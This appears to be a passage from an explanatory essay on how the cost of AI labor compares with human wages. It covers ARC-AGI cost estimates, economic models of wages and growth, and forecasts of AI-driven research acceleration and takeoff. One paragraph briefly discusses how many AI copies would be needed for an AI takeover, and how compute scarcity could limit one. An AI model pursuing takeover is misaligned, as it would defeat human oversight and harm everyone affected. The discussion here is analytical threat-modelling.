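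The $4,560 is an estimate, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by $80 per million, the price of the later o3-pro. It had changed its assumed price twice by December 2025. The Decoder reported that the version of o3 that went on sale in April 2025 scored only 41% to 53% at its low and medium settings.

The same score now costs two cents per puzzle. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% at that price in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). The ratio of AI cost to human cost fell from about 900 to 0.004 in 19 months, a 228,000-fold drop. The strongest models score 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

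This drop is probably far larger than buyers should expect for ordinary work. It is measured from an unusually wasteful o3 run, which used 172 times as much computing as the cheaper run to gain 12 percentage points. Developers have also had years to prepare their models for this kind of puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made up of games whose rules the player has to discover, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Divided across the 55 games mentioned in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, that is about $342 per game. People received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost about 19 times as much per game as a person who finished it.

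ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill "as efficiently as a human can". At its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the test's levels, but it was much less cost-efficient than people. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the test's games are far simpler than the real world.

### Should cost be part of the definition?

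The main argument for including cost is that AI's economic effects depend on it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord called AI's cost relative to human wages a key parameter for how the technology will affect society. If a human-level AI cost 10 cents an hour, companies would try to move all kinds of jobs to it. At $10,000 an hour, it might change very little at first.

Ord thinks early human-level AI could be expensive because developers can improve a model by letting it work longer on each task instead of spending more on training, and they then pay for that extra work every time the model is used. In his example, an AI that would have cost $1 an hour with enough training costs $10,000 an hour when the same ability comes from longer reasoning.

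High cost could also reduce some dangers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, pointed out that there might not be enough computing power to run the number of copies that an AI would need to take over. If the $5,000 an hour in the earlier example all went on H100 processors at $3 an hour, each AI expert would need about 1,700 of them. The computing power Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025 could then run only about 1,000 such experts. Researchers could also study the expensive version for years before it became common.

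A thousand top experts could still do a lot of good or harm. A project that needed 1,000 hours of the AI's work would cost $5 million. A drug company would pay that for an important discovery, and a government could easily afford it for a cyberattack. Safety rules that applied only after AI reached cost parity would come too late to prevent governments or companies from misusing it on this scale. This seems a strong reason to keep cost out of definitions that trigger safety rules.

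Cost parity also depends on whose wage the AI's cost is compared with. If an AI costs $50 to do an hour of human work, it could count as AGI in the United States but not in the Philippines.

If prices fall quickly, the choice of definition may not matter for long. The imagined AI would have to become 53 times cheaper to match a developer at $94 an hour. That would take about 19 months if its price fell 13-fold a year, the rate found on benchmarks, but nearly eight years if it fell 40% a year. Ord expects the price of such an AI to fall, and says the speed of that fall would determine when the AI spreads through society.

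### How the choice changes forecasts

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how much time a stricter cost condition adds. In one forecast, they start from when AI can do the required coding work at human cost and speed, then add the time until a company can run 30 times as many agents as it has engineers, each 30 times as fast. Lifland's median for the added time was 6.9 months, with an 80% range of one month to four years. Jurkovic's median was 6 months, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 13.5. These figures assume that AI keeps improving at its 2024 pace. In a second forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic cut the added time to four months because agents in METR's tests were already cheaper and faster than people.

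So in these forecasts the cost and speed condition moves the median date by only months. Other changes in wording can move it much further. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Cost doesn't explain this 69-year gap, because both questions concern what is feasible and, in the 2017 survey, both required machines to be cheaper than workers.

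Forecasts from different people are even harder to compare. FutureSearch's tracker of AGI forecasts uses a definition that requires "better quality, speed, and cost than humans". According to a passage from the tracker quoted in the discussion of mckennameyer's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, this definition is a stretch for some of the researchers included. Their dates may therefore differ partly because they are predicting different things.

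The cost condition can also determine whether a forecast was right. Suppose someone had predicted that AI would score 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024. If there is no cost limit, the prediction was correct, because o3 scored 87.5%. But that run cost an estimated $456,000, so the prediction was wrong under the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize used for its public leaderboard, or under a limit of $5 per puzzle.

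Even a published cost limit can leave room for dispute. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* restricts it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but ARC Prize announced Astra's $19,000 result as a record. Lifland and Jurkovic were more explicit in their forecast for RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. They count a model as reaching the target score only if it costs no more per task than a human.

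Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had to write a precise version of Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" before it could estimate the forecast's probability. A forecasting question with a cost condition should be equally precise about the human wage, whether failed attempts and checking count toward the AI's cost, and whose price for the AI to use. For o3, a different assumed token price could have reversed the answer.

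## What happens to wages and growth once AI labor is cheaper?

Cheap AI labor can lower wages or raise them, depending mainly on whether AI can do all the work or only part of it. If AI can do every task and the supply of chips keeps growing, most of the models below predict very fast economic growth and wages that collapse or stop rising. If some tasks still need people, cheap AI can make their work more valuable.

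### The ceiling on wages

For work that both AI and people can do, the models share one relation:

cost of an AI hour-equivalent = price of a processor-hour × processor-hours needed

Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour, a processor costs $3 an hour to build and run, and AI needs two processor-hours to do an hour of the translator's work. The AI then costs $6 for the same work. If there are enough processors for everyone, clients will switch to AI, and anyone who wants to keep translating will have to charge about $6 an hour too. Translators may still find other work at $30 an hour.

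The ceiling should include the cost of failures and checking. If a person paid $30 an hour spends 12 minutes checking the AI's work, the ceiling rises from $6 to $12.

### When computing power is scarce

Now suppose clients need the work of 1,000 translators, but there are only 200 processors. These can replace 100 translators, so clients still hire the other 900 at $30 an hour. A client would pay up to $15 for a processor-hour, because two processor-hours replace one hour of a translator's work. Competition for processors raises their price from $3 to $15, and the AI then costs as much as a translator. Wages stay the same, and the owners of the processors keep the gain. The price falls back toward $3 only when there are more than 2,000 processors, the number needed to replace all 1,000 translators.

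The ratio of AI costs to human wages can reach 1 either because AI has become more expensive or because wages have fallen.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models such a shortage for the whole economy. In the model, as the supply of computing grows, AI replaces more people, who then compete for the remaining jobs, so wages fall. Once AI does all the work it can, extra computing raises wages again, because plentiful AI output makes the tasks left to people more valuable. The return on computing falls until it matches the return on other capital.

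Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. If those rates continue, a shortage may be close. Epoch AI expects tokens from large models to get more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. It notes that Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours.

The demand figures are rough. The growth rate comes from counts of tokens processed by Google and by all providers together. These counts mix small models with large ones and cover a period when prices changed. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI assumed that every software engineer in the world who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as reported at Apple and Meta.

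*Ways to think about token pricing*, from July 2026, argues that the shortage is temporary. It attributes it to a sudden jump in demand from one use, software development, and expects data center spending of a trillion dollars or more to add supply. The chipmaker TSMC alone planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

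AI prices in late 2026 don't suggest a severe chip shortage. If chips were scarce enough to raise the price of AI labor to the human wage, the tokens for the 90-minute software task would cost about $141 instead of $1.31. But prices can stay low during a shortage if sellers ration with quotas.

### Restrepo: people earn the value of the computing they save

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out the long-run effects of the ceiling, assuming that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, that the world's computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive.

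Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps including live performance and hospitality, does not. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because the number of people can't grow as fast as the need for it. People can still do that work, but they earn only what they save in computing:

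wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace the person at their hardest task

The "hardest" task here is the one that takes an AI the most computing. People in supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than this formula gives, because otherwise automating their jobs would save money.

Suppose an economy's computers and its people can each do 100 units of work, and workers receive half of all income. If the computers' capacity grows to 10,000 units, output grows about 50-fold, but wages stay the same and workers' share of income falls to about 1%.

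The timing depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and the world's computers perform 10²¹, enough to match only 1,000 to 100,000 people. If computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has for AI chips, it would take about 9 to 13 years to match 8 billion people. Existing models need much less computing than a brain for the tasks they can do, so the change could come sooner.

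Restrepo also finds that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could form a separate economy without AI and earn their old wages there. But the basic model leaves out land and other scarce resources, which the separate economy would have to compete with AI companies to buy. Restrepo thinks this competition could do only limited harm, partly because AI would help expand the supply of these resources.

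In this model, wages fall to the AI's cost wherever people and AI do the same work, so the cost ratio moves to 1. Wages keep falling for as long as the computing AI needs for each task keeps shrinking. If the cost of the $6 translation kept falling 13-fold a year, the rate found on benchmarks, the most a person could earn for it after one year would be 46 cents.

How suddenly wages change depends on what was holding automation back. If it was a lack of computing, AI takes over each task gradually as computing becomes cheap enough. If it was a lack of know-how, a breakthrough can make AI far cheaper than people overnight, and those with no other task to move to take a sudden pay cut. Most of the ratios measured so far are well below 1 on tasks that AI can do, which fits the sudden case better. (OpenAI's o3, which first solved puzzles at about 900 times the human price, is an exception.)

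### Korinek and Suh: a race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh also account for ordinary capital, such as factories and machines. In their model, production requires many different tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. Capital can do the automated tasks, and only people can do the rest.

The table uses their formulas and starting values, with the starting levels of capital, output and wages set to 100.

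| Share of tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 100 | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 100 | 131 | 44 |
| 80% | 200 | 214 | 119 |
| 100% | 200 | 239 | 36 |

With the same amount of capital, more automation lowers wages because people crowd into fewer tasks. At 80% automation, doubling the capital reverses this fall, because the tasks left to people become the scarce part of production. At 100% automation, no amount of capital can reverse it, because no tasks are left that only people can do.

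The long-run result depends on how fast companies automate tasks. With the paper's parameter values, wages grow fastest when companies automate 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of remaining tasks automated each year | Rise with output | Grows about 2% a year |
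| Full automation in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation | Eventually grows 18% a year |
| Full automation in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Takes off sooner |
| Burst of automation, with many hard tasks left | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Grows as capital builds up |

The 18% growth rate follows largely from an assumption that each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year after full automation, and it isn't a forecast.

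Several extensions change the results for wages. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slowest scenario. If AI also speeds up research, wages can start rising again after a collapse. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people, or slow automation. Slowing it in the 20-year scenario keeps wages growing but eventually leaves output at a small fraction of what it could have been.

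In this model, wages can be high even when capital is much cheaper than labor for automated tasks. At the start, capital does an automated task for about 0.11 times the cost of labor, and wages are high because people are scarce where they are needed. After wages collapse, capital and labor cost the same for the task.

### How the remaining human tasks limit growth

Suppose making a product takes ten equal tasks, and AI can now do nine of them for free. If all the workers can move to the tenth task, output can rise tenfold, and so can pay. If only a tenth of the workers can do that task, output doesn't rise at all. Those few workers can charge far more, while the others can no longer earn anything from making the product.

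Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the same effect across industries. When machines make one industry's products cheap, that industry shrinks as a share of the economy, and essential work that is hard to automate makes up more of it. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Farming, for example, once dominated the economy and is now 0.8% of it. In the magazine's own growth model, which accounts for this effect, AI adds 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth, probably toward the lower end.

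Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that people can run with their own assumptions. In it, investment buys chips and research, which let AI do a larger share of tasks. Output then grows, and part of it pays for more chips. The simulation covers both extremes of the ten-task example, in which workers can either move to any remaining task or never change tasks. Growth is slower when workers can't change tasks, because the remaining tasks limit production more.

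In GATE, the computing needed to replace a worker rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task, and a task slightly too hard for the current AI model needs extra computing. Fast growth therefore requires AI to be cheap on hard tasks as well as easy ones. An AI-to-human cost ratio of 0.01 on simple tasks adds little to growth if AI costs more than people on the hardest tenth of tasks.

GATE doesn't calculate wages or prices, so it can't show how far pay would fall. It leaves out AI's effect on general research, which could make its growth estimates too low. But it assumes that a single planner makes all investments for the good of society, which could make the estimates too high.

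### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimates that the chance of wages falling below the bare minimum a person needs to survive is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

The argument treats AI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. When land and capital can't grow as fast, each extra worker adds less output, and competition brings everyone's wage down to that amount:

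output = technology × labor^*a* × capital^*b* × land^*c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. If AI increases labor tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would offset that fall. Barnett accepts that AI could raise wages for many years by speeding up innovation, but he expects innovation to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits, while land and energy stay scarce.

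On these numbers, the short-term danger to wages is that factories and infrastructure will grow more slowly than AI. The long-term danger is more remote, because if land were the only limit, labor and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages by 90%. Wages could fall much sooner if land is harder to replace than the formula assumes, or if AI companies bid up land prices and make food expensive.

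Wages can fall below subsistence only if AI can do an hour of human work for less than a person must earn per hour to stay alive. For someone who needs $16 a day and works eight hours, that is $2 an hour. In the 90-minute software example, the AI cost 87 cents per hour of human work, so tokens are already cheap enough on some tasks. But AI can't yet do all the others without expensive checking.

Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. How much other income each person has would depend on what they own or what the government pays them.

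### The comparative-advantage argument

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. The argument relies on *comparative advantage*, which a worker has in the job that requires them to give up the least valuable alternative.

In Smith's example, a fixed amount of computing can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. If the AI sees the patient, society gives up $2,000 of engineering. Society does better if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, for a total of $2,200.

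This holds only while computing has more valuable uses elsewhere. If the best engineering job left were worth $150, the computing would go to the medical appointment instead. The patient would get $1,000 of value for $150, and the human doctor couldn't compete even by working for free. Smith replies that a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for AI. Restrepo's model partly supports this, since the price of computing never falls to zero. But in that model the price also limits wages, so people's pay doesn't grow with the economy.

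The 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* stresses that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed, and that they depend on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips. Limits on energy and land don't qualify, because people need them too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after cars arrived because the land and care they needed had more profitable uses. Smith therefore favors laws to stop data centers from taking too much land and energy.

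Barnett points out that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. Someone whose best remaining job pays 50 cents an hour still has a comparative advantage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* questions whether most workers have the judgment and inside knowledge that would make them useful alongside AI. These replies seem right. Comparative advantage explains which work people would do, but their pay depends on how scarce computing is and how much their work adds.

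### What the data show so far

By measured cost, AI is much cheaper than people on many tasks, but there is little sign yet of wages falling to match. If the cost of AI fully capped what people earn for text labelling, the price of a human label should have dropped to a fraction of a cent. It barely changed between 2023 and 2026, though the tasks compared were different. Crowd workers can turn down badly paid jobs, and researchers still want human labels to check the AI against, so the effect may appear in how much work people get before it appears in their pay. The fall in global call-center employment is consistent with this, although AI may not be the only cause.

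History supports the idea that partial automation can raise wages. The median American's income grew by about 50% after inflation between 1974 and 2022, while machines took over many tasks. History is a much weaker guide to full automation, because no economy has experienced it.

AI has already contributed to growth, mainly through spending on construction and equipment. Epoch AI cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. That figure measures spending on things such as chips and data centers, so it doesn't depend on how many workers AI has replaced.

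## How do forecasts of rapid AI progress use the cost and number of AI workers?

Some forecasters expect a *takeoff*, a period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, mainly by speeding up AI research. Their models follow a company that runs AI researchers on its own chips. The amount of research labor it gets depends on what that labor costs:

AI research labor = computing budget × share used to run AI researchers / cost per hour-equivalent

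The company can run more copies of the AI or run them faster. The extra labor speeds up research, which makes the AI better and cheaper to run, so the company has more labor for the next round of research. Cost determines how much labor the company has, but the gain from that labor depends at least as much on how good the AI is at research.

### One pass through the loop

Romeo Dean worked through these steps in the compute forecast for AI 2027. In the last quarter of 2027, Dean's leading AI company spends $45 billion on computing power equal to 15 million H100 processors. It uses 6% of that, or $2.7 billion, to run about a million AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so:

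$2.7 billion / (1 million × 50 × 2,190) ≈ 2.5 cents per hour of human thinking

If an hour of human thinking counts as an hour-equivalent, this is less than a thousandth of a developer's $94. Because the copies run around the clock, they do as much thinking as 210 million full-time employees. (A more detailed table in the same forecast has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, also about 50 times human speed. That raises the cost to 4 cents.)

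The detailed table also shows how much faster Dean expects AI research to go than it would without AI:

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 4x |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million | 10x |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million | 50x |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million | 2,000x |

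Over the year, the copies' total output grows less than fourfold, while the research speed-up grows 500-fold. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore comes from the AI improving from a superhuman coder to a superintelligence. The research also makes the AI cheaper to run by shrinking the typical model from 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 2 trillion.

Dean calls the split of the company's computing a best guess. The overall computing budget has looked reasonable so far. Dean assumed the leading company would average 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI later put OpenAI's total for that year at 1.7 million. The scenario's dates were less certain than its title suggests. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

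### If an AI researcher costs ten times more

At 25 cents an hour instead of 2.5, the same 6% of the chips would supply the thinking of 21 million employees instead of 210 million. Research wouldn't slow down tenfold, though, because it also depends on experiments. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a rough formula, which Kwa (2026) uses to interpret data from Anthropic:

pace of research = labor^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

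Doubling the labor alone makes research 1.46 times as fast. Doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast.

The table applies this formula to Dean's company. In the forecast, 35% of the chips go to experiments and 59% go to training models, producing training data, serving customers and monitoring.

| Case | Chips for AI researchers | Chips for experiments | AI labor | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
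| Original cost | 6% | 35% | 100 | 100 |
| Ten times the cost, same shares | 6% | 35% | 10 | 28 |
| Ten times the cost, some experiment chips moved | 12% | 29% | 20 | 38 |
| Ten times the cost, best split of the same chips | 22.5% | 18.5% | 37.5 | 44 |
| Ten times the cost, all the labor kept | 60% | 35% | 100 | 100 |

The last option leaves only 5% of the chips for everything else, so the company could hardly train the better models its researchers design. The other options slow research by a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

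Greenblatt's formula may overstate the harm from losing AI researchers, because it measures labor by how much faster each researcher works, and losing nine tenths of the copies should hurt less than slowing every copy down tenfold. Dean also keeps the AI researchers' share of the chips at 6%, because a larger share would leave the company with plenty of research labor but too few chips to test its ideas. If that's right, the company could lose much of its AI labor with little effect.

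A tenfold higher cost might delay the full AI workforce only briefly. If the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 13-fold a year, as it has on benchmarks, the delay would be about 11 months.

### Greenblatt's case for fewer copies at first

A much larger cost difference could change the early part of a takeoff. The earlier estimates of tens or hundreds of millions of AI workers assumed that expert-level AI would be fairly cheap to run. Greenblatt, like Ord, thinks the first AI to match top experts might be very expensive, because it may reach that level by working much longer on each task.

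In Greenblatt's example, that AI costs ten times as much as a $300-an-hour expert. The leading company has $15 million worth of computing an hour, which is roughly OpenAI's 2024 spending tripled every year for three years. If all of it runs AI experts:

$15 million / $3,000 = 5,000 experts at any moment

Computers can work about four times as many hours as people, so this equals about 20,000 full-time experts. If AI researchers got only 6% of the computing, as in Dean's forecast, it would equal 1,200 full-time experts.

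Dean's company has a similar budget, about $20.5 million an hour, but gets the thinking of 210 million people from 6% of it. The gap comes from the cost of an hour-equivalent, which is 2.5 cents in one case and $3,000 in the other. Greenblatt's argument rests almost entirely on cost, since it takes expert-level ability as given and asks how many copies a company could run. (Dean's AI is superintelligent by then, so Dean's company has better researchers as well as more of them.)

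Greenblatt doesn't expect the shortage to last. GPT-4o mini was roughly 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and came out about 18 months later, which implies that costs fell 20-fold per year. If AI-assisted research raised that rate to 50-fold, the number of AI experts would grow from 20,000 to a million within a year. Greenblatt has also said the expensive period could last three months or less.

One reader objected that such a short delay would hardly matter. Greenblatt replied that once expert-level AI is cheap, the company can spend the old hourly price on an AI that is much better than the experts. It would then have abundant expert labor and a small amount of superhuman labor. Counting human-equivalent workers doesn't capture this, because the few superhuman copies may matter more than the millions of expert-level ones.

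### Why a million copies may not do a million people's research

AI researchers and experiments compete for the same chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that it takes researchers to come up with experiments worth running. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work 50 times as fast would make progress only 8.6 times as fast if the computing power for experiments stayed the same. Reaching Dean's 2,000-fold speed-up through faster work alone would require researchers a million times as fast as people.

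The main reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they are better at choosing which ones to run, a skill forecasters call *research taste*. An AI with excellent taste could learn more from one experiment than a person learns from a hundred, and the formula's labor term doesn't capture this well. Dean's 2,000-fold figure therefore depends on AI that is far better than people at research, and cheap copies of an average researcher wouldn't get close to it.

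Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a large team spends much of its time coordinating. A tenfold speed-up is more like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day than like hiring ten times as many researchers.

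Companies can partly avoid this problem by running fewer, faster copies, but the work then costs more. Dean estimates that a group of 1,000 future chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies are 30 times as quick but together produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens, so each hour-equivalent costs about 15 times as much. The slow copies are more cost-effective for work that is easy to split up, but the fast ones may be worth the extra cost for a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last.

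### When research makes researchers cheaper

Tom Davidson and the research organization Forethought model what happens after the first pass through the loop. Their key quantity, *r*, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles.

Suppose a doubling in efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and that research speeds up in proportion. Each new doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, because the easier ideas are gone, but twice as much labor is working on it. So:

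time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 2, the next takes 4.2 months and the one after that takes three. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes six months. If *r* is 0.5, the next two take one year and two years, so progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

A limit on the number of experiments makes acceleration harder. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the labor makes research only 1.46 times as fast, so each doubling in software efficiency comes faster than the last only if *r* is above about 1.8, instead of 1. But more efficient software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling in efficiency also let the company run twice as many useful experiments, the threshold would return to 1.

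In forecasts of rapid AI progress, the cost of AI labor matters most in the feedback loop where AI systems do research that makes AI more efficient. Each doubling in efficiency halves the cost of AI work equivalent to an hour of human labor. Capability matters too, because the loop can't start until AI can do most of the research. After that, an AI company can use each gain to run more copies of its AI or to run better ones.

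### METR's evidence from Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether the feedback loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

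The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 times.

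METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli disputes that share. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a good reason to give them more computing for experiments, which is separate from the computing it uses to train its main models. Counting the extra experiment computing as a separate cause reduces AI's share to less than half. The two views still lead to similar forecasts, since in Tadepalli's account Anthropic adds the computing because AI has made it more useful. But if Tadepalli is right, regulators could also slow progress by restricting computing for research.

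METR's estimate measures how fast the models improve, so the price of AI labor doesn't enter it. It also says little directly about how much labor AI adds. Others have tried to work that out:

- Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates from Greenblatt's formula that doubling the pace of research takes researchers who are about 3.5 times as productive.
- Cotra gets 4 to 9 times. Training computing drives part of AI progress and hasn't sped up, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labor and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor must be the square of that.
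- Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

In July, Kwa estimated productivity from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors were merging per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, researchers are √8, or about 2.8, times as productive, and research goes 1.8 times as fast. Kwa warns that AI may write longer code for the same job, or code nobody needed, either of which would lower the estimate.

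Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved a tenfold speed-up by hiring any number of people. If that is right, there is no meaningful ratio of AI cost to human wages for this use of AI, because no amount of spending on staff would produce the same result.

The bottlenecks in Dean's forecast haven't stopped the acceleration so far. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. The current gains therefore come mostly from people working with AI, and the takeoff Dean describes would need AI to take over those parts too.

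Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces regular measures of the share of the company's research that AI performs and how the company allocates its computing. These figures could replace guesses about the loop, such as Dean's 6% and 35%.

### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's result surprised many forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The AI Futures Project revised its dates within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening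 by November.

They now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that level, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods:

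| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress can accelerate without more chips | Sometime in 2027 |
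| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods extrapolate a measure of what AI can do or how much it helps, and none extrapolates the price of AI labor, so the forecast depends mainly on capability. Cost affects the last two methods, in which cheaper or better AI speeds up later research. It also affects whether the definition is met, because a company can replace its researchers only if it has enough chips to run the AI. The group's previous forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), made more use of what customers pay, adding AI companies' revenue as one way to predict when AI would automate coding.

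Most of the methods rely on Anthropic's internal data or its employees' reports, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be. The February date moves later when the simulations have to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because that implies AI's effect has been growing more slowly.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Life after work*, expects a much longer wait than the AI Futures Project does and doubts that a takeoff is near.

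This disagreement is also mainly about what AI will be able to do. Cheap AI labor could bring full automation sooner by making more research affordable, but only if that research produces the missing abilities. Erdil and the AI Futures Project could therefore agree that an hour of AI thinking costs 2.5 cents and still disagree by many years about when AI will replace human AI researchers.
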